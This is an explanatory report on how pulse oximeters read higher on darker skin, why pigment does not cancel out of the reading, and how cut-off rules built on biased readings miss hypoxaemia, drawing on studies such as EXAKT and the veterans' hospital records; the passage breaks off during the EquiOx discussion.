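# Biased sensors and the automated decisions that rely on them

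## From a sensor reading to an action

A sensor is biased when its readings are wrong in a consistent direction, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. A person who knows about the error can often allow for it. An automated system that uses each reading uncorrected acts on the error every time, and if the error is larger for some people, the system takes more wrong actions for them. The best-studied example in medicine is the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. It tends to read higher on darker skin.

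Suppose two hospital patients with COVID-19 both have an arterial blood oxygen level of 92%. Software on the ward recommends drug treatment for anyone whose oximeter reads below 94%. The first patient's oximeter reads 93% and the second's reads 95%, so the software recommends treatment only for the first, although both patients are equally short of oxygen and the software has no fault.

The patients are invented, but the 94% cut-off is real. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) covers 186 American hospitals that used it in their criteria for two COVID-19 drugs, remdesivir and dexamethasone. The paper does not describe those criteria as automated. It defines a patient as having an "unrecognized need for treatment" if the first arterial sample showed less than 94% while an oximeter reading within ten minutes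 of it showed 94% or more. The second patient meets this definition, and in the study Black and Hispanic patients met it more often than white patients did.

### Oxygen saturation and its cut-offs

Oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has oxygen bound to it. Hypoxaemia means too little oxygen in the blood. SaO2 is the saturation measured by a laboratory in a sample of arterial blood, and SpO2 is a pulse oximeter's estimate of SaO2. Staff watch SpO2 and order SaO2 tests only occasionally, because the oximeter clips on painlessly and gives a new reading every few seconds, while an arterial sample requires a needle and shows saturation only at the moment it was taken.

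A patient's condition doesn't change suddenly when blood oxygen saturation (SpO2) falls from 94% to 93%. But a doctor must either give a drug or withhold it, and a cut-off turns a continuous reading into a decision that a busy ward can make quickly and in the same way for everyone. Hospitals often used SpO2 cut-offs during the pandemic to guide treatment and to triage patients by urgency, according to *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025).

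When a reassuring SpO2 hides a low SaO2, the patient has occult hypoxaemia. Researchers disagree about which readings count as reassuring and which as low, and the systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* found that the definition varied between reports. Fawzy and colleagues used a narrow band of SpO2 readings, while *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, set no upper limit. In *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures*, Tekwe, Oladuti and colleagues (2026) report an analysis that used 90% as the threshold for both SpO2 and SaO2. The meta-analysis *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* included any study that met a looser minimum criterion.

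| Work | SaO2 | SpO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fawzy and colleagues | below 88% | 92% to 96% |
| *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* | below 88% | 92% or more |
| Tekwe and colleagues | below 90% | 90% or more |
| *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (minimum) | 88% or less | above 88% |

The definition affects which patients count as having occult hypoxaemia, so a rate means little without its SaO2 and SpO2 cut-offs. A patient with an SaO2 of 89% and an SpO2 of 93% has it only by the third definition. A patient with 87% and 97% has it by every definition except the first. The second patient in the opening example, at 92% and 95%, does not have it by any definition but still went without treatment.

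### The chain from patient to action

The oxygen saturation of the patient's blood is the true value, the quantity the sensor is meant to measure. The sensor picks up a raw signal, which in an oximeter is the light that passes through the finger. A formula inside the device converts that signal into a reading. The manufacturer fits the formula beforehand by calibration, which means collecting raw signals alongside reference measurements and finding the rule that best maps the signals to those measurements. Reference measurements are more accurate and usually more expensive measurements of the same quantity, here SaO2. The device's reading then goes to the procedure that chooses the action.

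The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) is an international body that publishes the standard vocabulary of measurement. Its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes measurement as a process that produces an estimate of a true value, together with a statement of the estimate's uncertainty, for use in making decisions. The statement of uncertainty is easily lost before the system acts. The computer in the example receives only "95", with no indication that the true value might be 92.

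Tekwe and colleagues describe a similar chain for digital health devices in general, from measurement system to digital measure to decision rule to action. Their measurement system includes the sensor, firmware, calibration, where on the body the device sits, how the wearer behaves, and gaps in the data. An error can enter at any of these points, and the number that reaches the decision rule does not show where the error came from.

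It is also impossible to tell whether the number is wrong without a reference measurement. Tekwe and colleagues compared two brands of continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the skin that tracks blood sugar, in 45 people who wore both at once. Doctors consider it a sign of trouble when a person's blood sugar is below 70 mg/dL more than 4% of the time. Seventeen of the 45 people were over that limit according to one brand, and none were according to the other. At least one brand must have been misleading for those 17 people, but we can't tell which from the comparison alone, because neither device is a reference for the other.

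### Offset and random error

The error in a reading has two parts, and they behave very differently. Write x for the true value and r for the reading. Then

r = x + b + e

where b is the offset, the systematic part of the error, and e is the random error. In the JCGM vocabulary the systematic part "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement, and its cause may be known or unknown. The random part varies unpredictably, by the JCGM's definition, and the usual assumption is that it averages to zero. Many papers call b "bias" or "statistical bias". In the opening example x is 92 for both patients, b is 1 for the first and 3 for the second, and e happens to be zero.

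Averaging n readings of an unchanged true value x gives x + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n, where b is the offset. If the random errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the last term has standard deviation σ/√n, so averaging a hundred readings cuts the random error to a tenth. Successive readings from one clip are rarely independent, so the real gain is smaller. Averaging neither reduces the offset nor reveals its size. Anyone who knows the size can subtract it, so a statistics textbook from Macmillan is a little too strict in calling for a better instrument to remedy bias.

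Averaging can even make the outcome worse. Suppose both patients' readings have a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single reading falls below the 94% cut-off about 69% of the time for the first patient and about 31% of the time for the second. If the computer instead averages a hundred independent readings, the first patient is almost certain to get treatment, but the second patient's chance drops below one in a million, because averaging removes most of the random error that sometimes brought a single reading below the cut-off.

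Tekwe and colleagues make the same point about smoothing, a method related to averaging that evens out the jagged curve from an activity tracker. The smoothed curve looks more coherent but keeps any systematic error. In simulations, methods that explicitly corrected the measurement error reduced the error in the estimated link between activity and body fat by roughly 80% to 90%, compared with no correction.

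Averaging becomes useful again when a reference measurement is available. Subtracting x from each reading leaves b + e, and averaging enough of these differences makes e negligible, leaving b. Researchers estimate an oximeter's offset this way. Fawzy and colleagues had more than 213,000 SaO2 results to pair with oximeter readings. The ten-minute window matters because a patient's saturation can change between the oximeter reading and the blood draw, and any such change appears in the difference as sensor error.

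Suppose a sensor has a different constant offset for each patient, such as 1 point for one and 3 for another. Across a thousand patients, these offsets vary and look like random error, so a study that pools everyone will report them as part of the spread. But each patient's offset is the same at every reading, so averaging repeated readings from one patient will not remove it.

### How the error can vary

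The simplest case is an offset that is the same for everyone, such as a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high. The offset doesn't change the order of people by weight, and subtracting two kilograms from each reading corrects it.

A group-dependent offset differs between kinds of people or conditions. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, SpO2 exceeded SaO2 by an average of 3.5 points in white children and 4.3 in Black children, with a standard deviation of 5.0 in both groups. Most of the average error is common to both groups. Subtracting 3.5 points from every reading would eliminate the white children's average error but leave the Black children's readings 0.8 points too high on average.

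The offset may also change with the true value. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, a scoping review, concluded that the oximeter's error on darker skin increases as SaO2 falls to hypoxaemic levels, where accuracy matters most. An offset that varies in this way also makes it less reliable to act on changes in the reading instead of its level. If b is constant, it cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. Suppose the true saturation falls from 96% to 91%. With a constant offset of 3 points, the readings fall from 99% to 94%, which is still a drop of 5 points. If the offset grows from 1 to 2.5 points as saturation falls, the readings go from 97% to 93.5%, and the measured drop is only 3.5 points.

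Sleep clinics use such drops to grade sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens at night. Under a common rule, a breathing disturbance counts towards severity only if SpO2 falls by 4%. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues identified disturbances from patients' airflow and counted how many met the rule. In two separate groups of participants, the share was about a fifth lower among Black people than among white people, while a score based on heart rate showed no comparable difference. An offset that grows as saturation falls could produce this result, but a constant offset could not. The researchers used airflow and heart rate for comparison, not arterial blood, so saturation may really have fallen less in some of the Black participants.

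Random error can also differ between groups. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* uses figures from an earlier study, where the spread of errors was 4.48 points for Black patients and 3.80 for white patients, and the average errors were 1.16 and 0.44. Even if the average errors were equal, the group with the wider spread would have more readings far from the true value, and correcting the average would not narrow that spread.

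The last of these is drift, an offset that changes with time. In its entry *4.21 instrumental drift*, the JCGM limits the term to changes in the instrument, not in the thing it measures. A kitchen scale drifts if its spring slackens over the years, so that the same bag of flour seems heavier each year. Checking the scale on the day of purchase therefore can't show whether it will be accurate in its fifth year.

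### Optimizers and misbehaviour

In this report, an optimizer is any procedure that picks actions to meet a goal. It can be as simple as a fixed cut-off, such as "propose treatment below 94%". A feedback controller keeps adjusting an action to hold a reading near a target, as an insulin pump does with blood sugar or an autopilot does with the angle of a wing. A trained model learns from past records to predict something, such as which patients will deteriorate, and its prediction triggers an action. A learned policy picks the action itself, based on what it has found by trial or from data about which actions tend to score well.

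All of these work from r and have no separate access to x. A nurse who strictly applies the 94% rule also acts on r alone, but can still notice that the patient is struggling for breath.

A system misbehaves when it takes an action that is wrong by its own goal, given the true value. Let G(a, x) be how well action a serves the goal when the true value is x. An optimizer that treats its reading r as the true value picks the action with the highest G(a, r). It misbehaves if another action would have had a higher G(a, x). Many sensor errors don't cause misbehaviour. For example, a patient whose SaO2 is 85% and whose oximeter reads 88% is still well under the cut-off and still gets the drug. Random error can cause misbehaviour in either direction, while an offset causes it in the same direction each time. A more capable optimizer doesn't prevent this, because it only finds the best action for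 r more reliably.

The definition works only if the goal refers to the true value. The hospital's goal is to treat people who are short of oxygen, and it uses the oximeter reading to find them. If the goal were only to treat everyone whose oximeter reads below 94%, the computer would have acted correctly for both patients.

A badly chosen goal is a different fault from a biased sensor. If the system would have acted correctly given the true value x instead of the reading r, the sensor caused the error. A program that discharges patients to free as many beds as possible would send the wrong people home even if every oximeter were perfectly accurate.

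An offset caused by tampering follows the same equation, but the person causing it can remove it during a test. An office worker who holds a mug of hot tea against the thermostat to start the air conditioning, for example, can take the mug away when the engineer comes to test the thermostat and put it back afterwards. Nobody is deliberately causing the oximeter's offset, so it will still be present during a test, provided the test includes the people whose readings it affects.

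## How a pulse oximeter works and where skin colour enters

A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation from the colour of blood. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs more infrared light and less red light than haemoglobin without oxygen. In 1974, Takuo Aoyagi, an engineer at the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, presented a way to use this difference, according to *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* (Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann, 2024).

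### From light to a reading

A typical finger clip holds two light-emitting diodes (LEDs) on one side and a light detector on the other. One LED emits red light with a wavelength of about 660 nanometres (nm), and the other emits infrared light, usually at about 940 nm. Skin, bone and the blood in the veins also absorb some of the light passing through the finger, so the device has to separate their absorption from that of the arterial blood.

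It does this by using the pulse. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the fingertip, and the light reaching the detector dims slightly before it recovers. The signal for each colour therefore has a steady part, the average light level, and a pulsing part, the size of the swing. Engineers call these DC and AC, after direct and alternating current. The pulse accounts for only 2% to 5% of the total absorption, according to Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*. The device then computes the "ratio of ratios":

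R = (AC_red/DC_red) / (AC_ir/DC_ir)

R depends on saturation because of the Beer–Lambert law, by which light fades exponentially as it passes through an absorbing substance. For a small pulse, the law gives AC/DC ≈ ε · ΔC · l. Here ε is how strongly the arterial blood absorbs that colour, ΔC is the extra haemoglobin that arrives with each beat, and l is the length of the light's path. The extra haemoglobin is the same for both colours, so it cancels:

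R = (ε_red · l_red) / (ε_ir · l_ir)

Each ε is a mixture of the values for haemoglobin with oxygen (ε_O) and without it (ε_D), weighted by the true saturation x:

ε = (x/100) · ε_O + (1 − x/100) · ε_D

As x rises, the blood absorbs less red and more infrared light, and R falls. If the two path lengths were known, these equations would give x. An oximeter cannot measure them in each finger, so manufacturers assume that their ratio is the same for everyone and find the curve relating R to SpO2 by experiment. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* gives the curve as a straight line, SpO2 = C1 − C2 · R. Most modern devices store the curve as a look-up table.

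Manufacturers keep their curves secret, so we use SpO2 = 118 − 33R for illustration. On this curve, a change of 0.03 in R moves the reading by about one point. Cao, Mehta and colleagues give this as typical in *Scaling of Algorithmic Bias in Pulse Oximetry with Signal-to-Noise Ratio*. Suppose the red signal has a steady part of 1,000 units and a pulse of 16, and the infrared signal has a steady part of 2,000 and a pulse of 40. Then R is 1.6% divided by 2.0%, or 0.8, and SpO2 is 91.6%, which the screen shows as 92%. If R were 0.7, the screen would show 95%, so an error of 0.1 in R is enough to produce the second patient's reading in the opening example.

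### Why pigment should cancel out

Melanin, the main pigment in skin, lies in the outer layer, the epidermis, and does not pulse with the heartbeat. In the ideal case it acts like a tinted window that lets through a fixed fraction of each colour. Suppose it passes half the red light and 90% of the infrared:

| Signal | DC | AC | AC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, no pigment | 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Infrared, no pigment | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |
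| Red, with pigment | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| Infrared, with pigment | 1,800 | 36 | 2.0% |

The pigment absorbs much more red than infrared light, but at each wavelength it reduces the pulsing (AC) and steady (DC) parts of the signal by the same factor. AC/DC therefore stays the same at both wavelengths, and R, the red AC/DC divided by the infrared AC/DC, stays at 0.8.

Narayana Swamy, He and colleagues (2024), in *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones*, tested this by placing synthetic melanin filters in front of the detectors of home and hospital oximeters. The readings did not change, although two hospital devices gave no reading through the darkest filter. The pulse came from an electronic simulator that varied the brightness of its own lamps, so the test confirms the table's arithmetic but leaves out how real blood absorbs different wavelengths. The researchers caution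 that it does not settle what happens in living tissue.

A 1990 study of 54 patients on ventilators, by Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin, had already suggested that the effect of skin pigment does not fully cancel out of the reading. A target reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in white patients, but Black patients needed a target of 95%.

In a laboratory study of healthy volunteers, *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005) tested three oximeters on 11 people with dark skin and 10 with light skin. When SaO2 was between 60% and 70%, the readings were on average 3.56 points too high in the dark-skinned group and 0.37 points too high in the light-skinned group. The difference between the groups ranged from 2.35 to 4.30 points, depending on the device. It shrank at higher saturations. When SaO2 was above 80%,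 the average error in dark-skinned volunteers was at most 0.93 points, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF).

The same three researchers tested clip-on and adhesive sensors on 36 people in *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007). Dark skin again raised the readings at low saturation, and the adhesive sensors had the larger error. In dark-skinned volunteers with low saturation, the instruments disagreed by up to 10 points. These studies were small, and most of the effect appeared at saturations well below the cut-offs that hospitals act on. Field studies since 2020 have looked at ordinary patients.

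### Why it does not cancel

An explanation of the pigment effect has to account for why the readings in these results are too high and why the error grows as saturation falls. The best-supported explanation is based on the range of wavelengths an LED emits, which can span more than 80 nm, as Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) note in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly, so the red light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs this longer-wavelength light less, so the red pulse looks weaker and R falls.

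A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose half of the red light reaching the detector has a shorter wavelength and half a longer one, and that the pulse dims the shorter by 2.0% and the longer by 1.2%. The average is 1.6%, as in the table. Now add a pigment that passes 30% of the shorter-wavelength light and 50% of the longer. The average dimming becomes

(0.3 × 2.0% + 0.5 × 1.2%) / (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.5%

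If the infrared ratio stays at 2.0%, R drops to 0.75 and the screen shows 93% instead of 92%, although the blood has not changed. The pigment still passes a fixed fraction of the light at each wavelength, but it changes the mix of wavelengths that the detector averages.

This also explains why the error grows at low saturation. Near 660 nm, absorption changes steeply with wavelength for haemoglobin without oxygen but hardly at all for haemoglobin with oxygen, so a small shift in the red light makes little difference when nearly all the haemoglobin carries oxygen. In the infrared, both absorption curves are fairly flat.

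Simulations and measurements support this explanation. In *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, Blaney and Fantini (2026) modelled a finger as a slab of tissue with a melanin filter on each face. With light of a single wavelength, the curve that converts R to saturation was the same for every amount of melanin. With LED light, the curve changed with melanin, and the error grew with more pigment, lower saturation and a wider spread of wavelengths. For their main results, they used a spread of 50 nm, the upper end of what they expect in real oximeters. They also describe measurements by Bierman and colleagues on 31 people. Switching between broad and single-wavelength light changed R by an amount that depended on skin pigment.

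Pologe and colleagues tested the idea with nail polish, which also absorbs shorter red wavelengths more strongly. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers at eight saturation levels and put either a clear or a painted glass slide in the light path. The polish shifted the centre of the red LED's light by about 7 nm. With the painted slide, an LED oximeter read too high at low saturations. The readings of a prototype that used lasers, which emit almost a single wavelength, did not shift.

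They then tested 18 volunteers, nine with very dark skin and nine with very light skin. The average error was higher in the dark-skinned group by 0.80 points on one LED device and 2.22 on another, but by only 0.27 on the laser prototypes. The result fits the explanation, but the prototypes differed from the commercial devices in more than their light source, and four of the five authors worked for the company that owns them.

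Another possible cause is a change in the light's path. Light scatters repeatedly inside a finger, so its path is longer than the finger is thick, and the length depends on the wavelength. The curve from R to SpO2 assumes that the ratio of the red and infrared path lengths, l_red/l_ir, is the same for everyone, but Al-Halawani and colleagues point out that pigment affects both absorption and scattering. The evidence for this cause comes mainly from simulation. *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions* (2024) simulated light passing through tissue and found that the curve differed between skin tones even when the red and infrared light each had a single wavelength. Blaney and Fantini suggest that this may partly reflect modelling choices, such as letting the veins pulse with the arteries. They also allow that both effects may be real and add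 together.

Weak signals are a less convincing explanation for readings that are too high. Dark skin lets less light through, so electrical noise makes up a larger share of the signal. Cao and colleagues showed mathematically that this noise can shift the average of R as well as scatter its values. A device that measures the pulse from the highest and lowest points of the signal tends to pick points that noise has made more extreme, so it overestimates AC. In the example without pigment, noise that adds one unit to each pulse raises the red from 16 to 17 and the infrared from 40 to 41. R rises to 0.83, and the reading falls to 90.6%. With the pigment in the table, the same noise lowers the reading to 89.1%.

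By this calculation, a weak red signal makes the reading too low, whereas the studies of patients and volunteers found readings that were too high. Noise would raise the reading only if it affected the infrared pulse proportionally more than the red one. Cao and colleagues tested their equations by adding artificial noise to a recording from one person's finger, so the size of the effect in commercial oximeters remains uncertain. The effect may still explain why, at low saturations, the prototypes in the laser study read slightly lower in dark-skinned volunteers than in light-skinned ones. Pologe and colleagues suggest that weak signals or chance caused this difference.

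### Fitting the curve on volunteers

To connect R with saturation, researchers have healthy volunteers breathe air mixed with extra nitrogen, which lowers the oxygen in their blood. The researchers hold the saturation steady at a series of levels. At each level, they record the oximeter's signal and draw blood through a thin tube in an artery to measure SaO2. The manufacturer fits the curve to such pairs of R and SaO2, and later checks the finished device in the same kind of session.

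Researchers can safely lower a volunteer's oxygen only so far. *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024), a summary by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives 70% to 100% as an example range for accuracy tests. Manufacturers usually extrapolate the curve below the levels that volunteers reach, according to *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*. In bench tests by Narayana Swamy and colleagues, oximeters disagreed more at low values. Their readings ranged from 96% to 98% when the simulator produced an R of 0.65, and from 66% to 76% at an R of 1.4. The researchers suggest that manufacturers have too little human data at low saturations.

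The choice of volunteers matters because the curve is a compromise between them. Suppose the true relation is x = 118 − 33R in light-skinned people and x = 115 − 33R in dark-skinned people. If both groups cover the same range of R, an ordinary least-squares fit puts the curve between the two lines, in proportion to the number of measurements from each group. The offset b is then the fitted curve minus the true relation:

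| Share of measurements from dark-skinned volunteers | Fitted curve | b, light skin | b, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 118 − 33R | 0 | +3 |
| 15% | 117.55 − 33R | −0.45 | +2.55 |
| 50% | 116.5 − 33R | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 115 − 33R | −3 | 0 |

Changing the mix moves the error from one group to the other, but the gap between them stays at three points. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* makes the same argument and estimates that about 85% of the people in calibration studies usually have light skin. A curve fitted mostly on dark-skinned people would instead give readings that are too low for light-skinned patients and cause false alarms. No single curve can be right for everyone as long as the relation between R and saturation depends on skin colour, so the manufacturer's compromise at calibration affects every later reading.

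The volunteers are also healthy, whereas many patients who depend on an oximeter are seriously ill. The FDA says that applying the volunteers' results to these patients remains a challenge, partly because critically ill patients often receive drugs that affect their blood vessels.

### Low blood flow, cold and motion

An oximeter can be wrong for reasons unrelated to skin colour. When the patient moves, blood in the veins also moves, and the device may register this as the arterial pulse. If the movement makes the red and infrared signals vary by the same large percentage, R approaches 1, and the illustrative curve gives 85% whatever the true saturation. A clip that is too tight can also make the veins pulse, which lowers the reading. Salyer reports in *Neonatal and Pediatric Pulse Oximetry* that better signal processing has made some oximeters much more reliable when the patient moves or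 has poor blood flow.

Small movements of the clip may matter more on dark skin. Melanin is unevenly distributed, so light that enters at a slightly different angle passes through a different amount of it. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* reports that repeated measurements of R on the same person varied more in people with more pigment. Pologe and colleagues add that in many dark-skinned people the finger is much darker just behind the base of the nail than under the nail, so the result can depend on how far the finger goes into the clip. This variation should add random error e as well as an offset. But Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus found no wider spread of errors in their dark-skinned volunteers, so the evidence is mixed.

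Blood loss, low blood pressure and cold reduce blood flow to the fingers and shrink the pulse, while the electrical noise stays the same. If the pulse in the example without pigment shrinks to a quarter of its size, the red and infrared swings are 4 and 10 units. The same one unit of noise raises R to 0.91 and lowers the reading to 88%, compared with 90.6% when the pulse was strong.

Low blood flow and dark skin can also act together. In *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry*, Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues (2024) compared 9,763 oximeter readings with arterial samples from 146 healthy volunteers. They measured blood flow by the perfusion index, which is the infrared pulse as a percentage of the steady infrared light, and counted anything below 1% as low. According to Pologe and colleagues' summary of the results, darker skin raised the readings, and low blood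 flow appeared to make this worse. Cao and colleagues' calculation does not readily explain this combination, because noise in a weak red signal should lower the reading. Commercial oximeters may process weak signals differently from the simple method in that calculation, but their manufacturers do not publish the details.

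## How large the pulse oximeter's error is

On average, skin colour has a small effect on a pulse oximeter's reading. In recent large hospital studies, the average error was roughly 0.5 to 2 percentage points higher in people with dark skin than in people with light skin, or in Black patients than in white patients. But this difference can more than double the share of low saturations that the device misses. The difference also varies widely between devices.

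### Measures of skin tone and error

The individual typology angle (ITA) comes from a spectrophotometer, a handheld instrument that shines light on the skin and measures the colour that comes back. The calculation uses two of the instrument's outputs: L*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b*, which rises as the skin becomes yellower. In degrees,

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

A hand with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an ITA of 45°. A hand with the same b* but an L* of 35 has an ITA of −45°. Researchers commonly call skin very light at 55° or more, light from 41°, intermediate from 28°, tan from 10°, brown from −30° and dark below −30°.

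The Monk Skin Tone scale, named after the sociologist Ellis Monk, is a palette of ten shades from which an observer picks the one closest to the person's skin. The method is quick and cheap and needs no instrument, but as with any colour chart, the result depends on the lighting and the observer's eye.

Accuracy root mean square (ARMS) is the usual summary of an oximeter's total error. To compute it, researchers take the difference between SpO2 and SaO2 in each pair of measurements, square the differences, average them and take the square root. If the offset b is constant and the random error has standard deviation σ, then

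ARMS = √(b² + σ²)

Squaring removes the sign of the error, so a device that reads two points too high has the same ARMS as one that reads two points too low, although only the first hides hypoxaemia. ARMS also depends mostly on whichever is larger, the offset or σ. With a σ of 3 points, raising the offset from 0 to 1 point raises ARMS only from 3.0 to 3.2.

### Evidence from hospital records

In 2020 a University of Michigan group published a letter on oximeters and race in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. More research followed in the next two years than in the previous two decades, according to Carolyn Hendrickson of the University of California, San Francisco, quoted in Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry 'challenging' in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025).

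The Michigan researchers used existing records from two sets of patients. One set was receiving extra oxygen at the university's hospital in 2020, and the other was in intensive care at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The researchers took oximeter readings of 92% to 96% that had an arterial sample within ten minutes, and counted how often SaO2 was below 88%:

| Patients | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
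| University of Michigan Hospital | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| Intensive care, 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

When a pulse oximeter gave a reassuring reading, arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2) was actually low about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Adjusting the Michigan hospital's figures for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed them.

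*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* examined the same question in less severely ill patients. It used 30,039 pairs of readings from the general wards of American veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2019, excluding days when a patient was in intensive care. When SpO2 was 92% or more, SaO2 was below 88% in 19.6% of the pairs from Black patients and 15.6% of those from white patients. The gap was still 4.0 percentage points after adjustment for age, sex and illnesses.

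Both rates are higher than the Michigan hospital's, which is odd because these patients were less ill. Problems with the blood samples may partly explain this. The records did not show whether the laboratory had measured SaO2 directly, and blood drawn from a vein by mistake would look like severe hypoxaemia. The researchers discarded values below 70% to limit such mistakes. Any that remained would have added false cases to both groups and made the ratio between their rates look smaller.

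Median SaO2 was almost the same in the two groups, at 94.0% in white patients and 94.3% in Black patients, but median SpO2 was 95% and 97%. The average error was 2.3 points in white patients and 4.0 in Black patients. ARMS, which combines the average error with the spread of the errors, was about 7.0 points in white patients and 8.3 in Black patients. American regulators expect 3 points or less in laboratory tests.

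On about 3,000 occasions, a patient had two pairs of oximeter and blood-sample measurements on the same day. When the first pair showed no occult hypoxaemia, the second showed it in 2.5% of white patients and 6.5% of Black patients. For Black patients, a good match in the first pair is therefore weaker evidence that later oximeter readings that day are accurate.

### EXAKT: five home oximeters in intensive care

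During the pandemic, the National Health Service (NHS) in England gave fingertip oximeters to people with COVID-19 to use at home. It advised them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less and to go to an emergency department at 92% or less. The NHS later raised concerns about the devices' accuracy, and the country's public research funder commissioned a study called EXAKT.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five of the models on 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units. Staff put two of the oximeters on the same hand and recorded the readings once they settled. They then immediately took a routine blood sample from a tube already in the patient's artery. This produced 5,656 samples and 11,018 pairs. The researchers measured ITA on the back of the hand and deliberately recruited more people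 with darker skin than a random sample would contain. About half the patients had brown or dark skin.

All five models gave higher readings on darker skin. At the same SaO2, a patient with an ITA of −44°, the median of the dark group, had a reading 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than a patient with an ITA of 46°, depending on the model.

Martin and colleagues then looked at the false-negative rate, which is the share of samples with an SaO2 of 92% or less for which the oximeter read above the cut-off. With the 94% cut-off, the rate across the five models ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for a light-skinned patient and from 7.6% to 62.2% for a dark-skinned one. Depending on the model, the dark-skinned patient's rate was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher, and 2.3 to 7.1 times as high.

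These ranges overlap. A light-skinned patient using the worst model was more likely to get falsely reassuring readings than a dark-skinned patient using the best one. The choice of device can therefore matter more than skin colour for an individual patient.

Darker skin also brought fewer false alarms, because higher readings fall below the cut-off less often. A higher cut-off for dark-skinned patients would not make the two groups equal, because the area under the ROC curve also tended to fall with darker skin. This area is the probability that a patient with a low SaO2 has a lower reading than a patient without one. Adding the same number to every reading would leave it unchanged, so the readings on darker skin were somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of patient apart, as well as being higher. In the Michigan letter, the areas differed similarly, at 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89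 for white patients.

EXAKT provides less evidence on severe hypoxaemia, because only 95 of the 5,656 samples had an SaO2 below 88%. Its estimates of occult hypoxaemia are therefore imprecise, although they also tended to rise with darker skin. The patients were also far sicker than people who check their oxygen at home, and poor blood flow to the patients' fingers may have increased the effect of skin tone.

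### Why average error and ARMS missed the gap

The usual measures of accuracy would not have revealed this difference in missed cases. ARMS showed no clear pattern across skin tones in EXAKT, and at high saturations the average error was closer to zero on dark skin.

This happens because all five models read too high when SaO2 was low and too low when it was high. Dark skin shifts the readings further upward, which increases the first error and reduces the second. Most patients' saturation is high most of the time (the median SaO2 in EXAKT was 96%), so an average over all the samples mainly reflects the range where the shift reduces the error.

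Suppose that 84% of samples have an SaO2 of 98% and the rest have 90%. The oximeter reads one point higher on dark skin at both levels, and the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points in everyone:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Offset when SaO2 is 98% | −2 | −1 |
| Offset when SaO2 is 90% | +1 | +2 |
| Average error, all samples | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| ARMS, all samples | 2.7 | 2.3 |
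| Chance of a reading above 94% when SaO2 is 90% | 7% | 16% |

This oximeter performs better on dark skin than on light skin as measured by average error and ARMS. But among patients who are short of oxygen, it is more than twice as likely to miss those with dark skin as those with light skin.

Calculating ARMS only at low saturations doesn't help much. For the samples at 90%, ARMS is 2.2 on light skin and 2.8 on dark skin. This difference is modest compared with the difference in missed cases, because random error contributes so much to both values. Martin and colleagues also found that random error was the main component of ARMS in their devices, and that ARMS was insensitive to differences in offset of this size.

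### EquiOx: readings that were too low

Another large study, EquiOx, appears to contradict EXAKT. Hendrickson presented it in March 2025. It enrolled 631 intensive care patients at a San Francisco hospital, and research staff at the bedside recorded SpO2 at the moment of the blood draw, 1,760 times in all. The median error was −1.7 points, so the oximeters typically read too low. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* reports that they did so in every skin-tone group. ARMS was 3.9 points.

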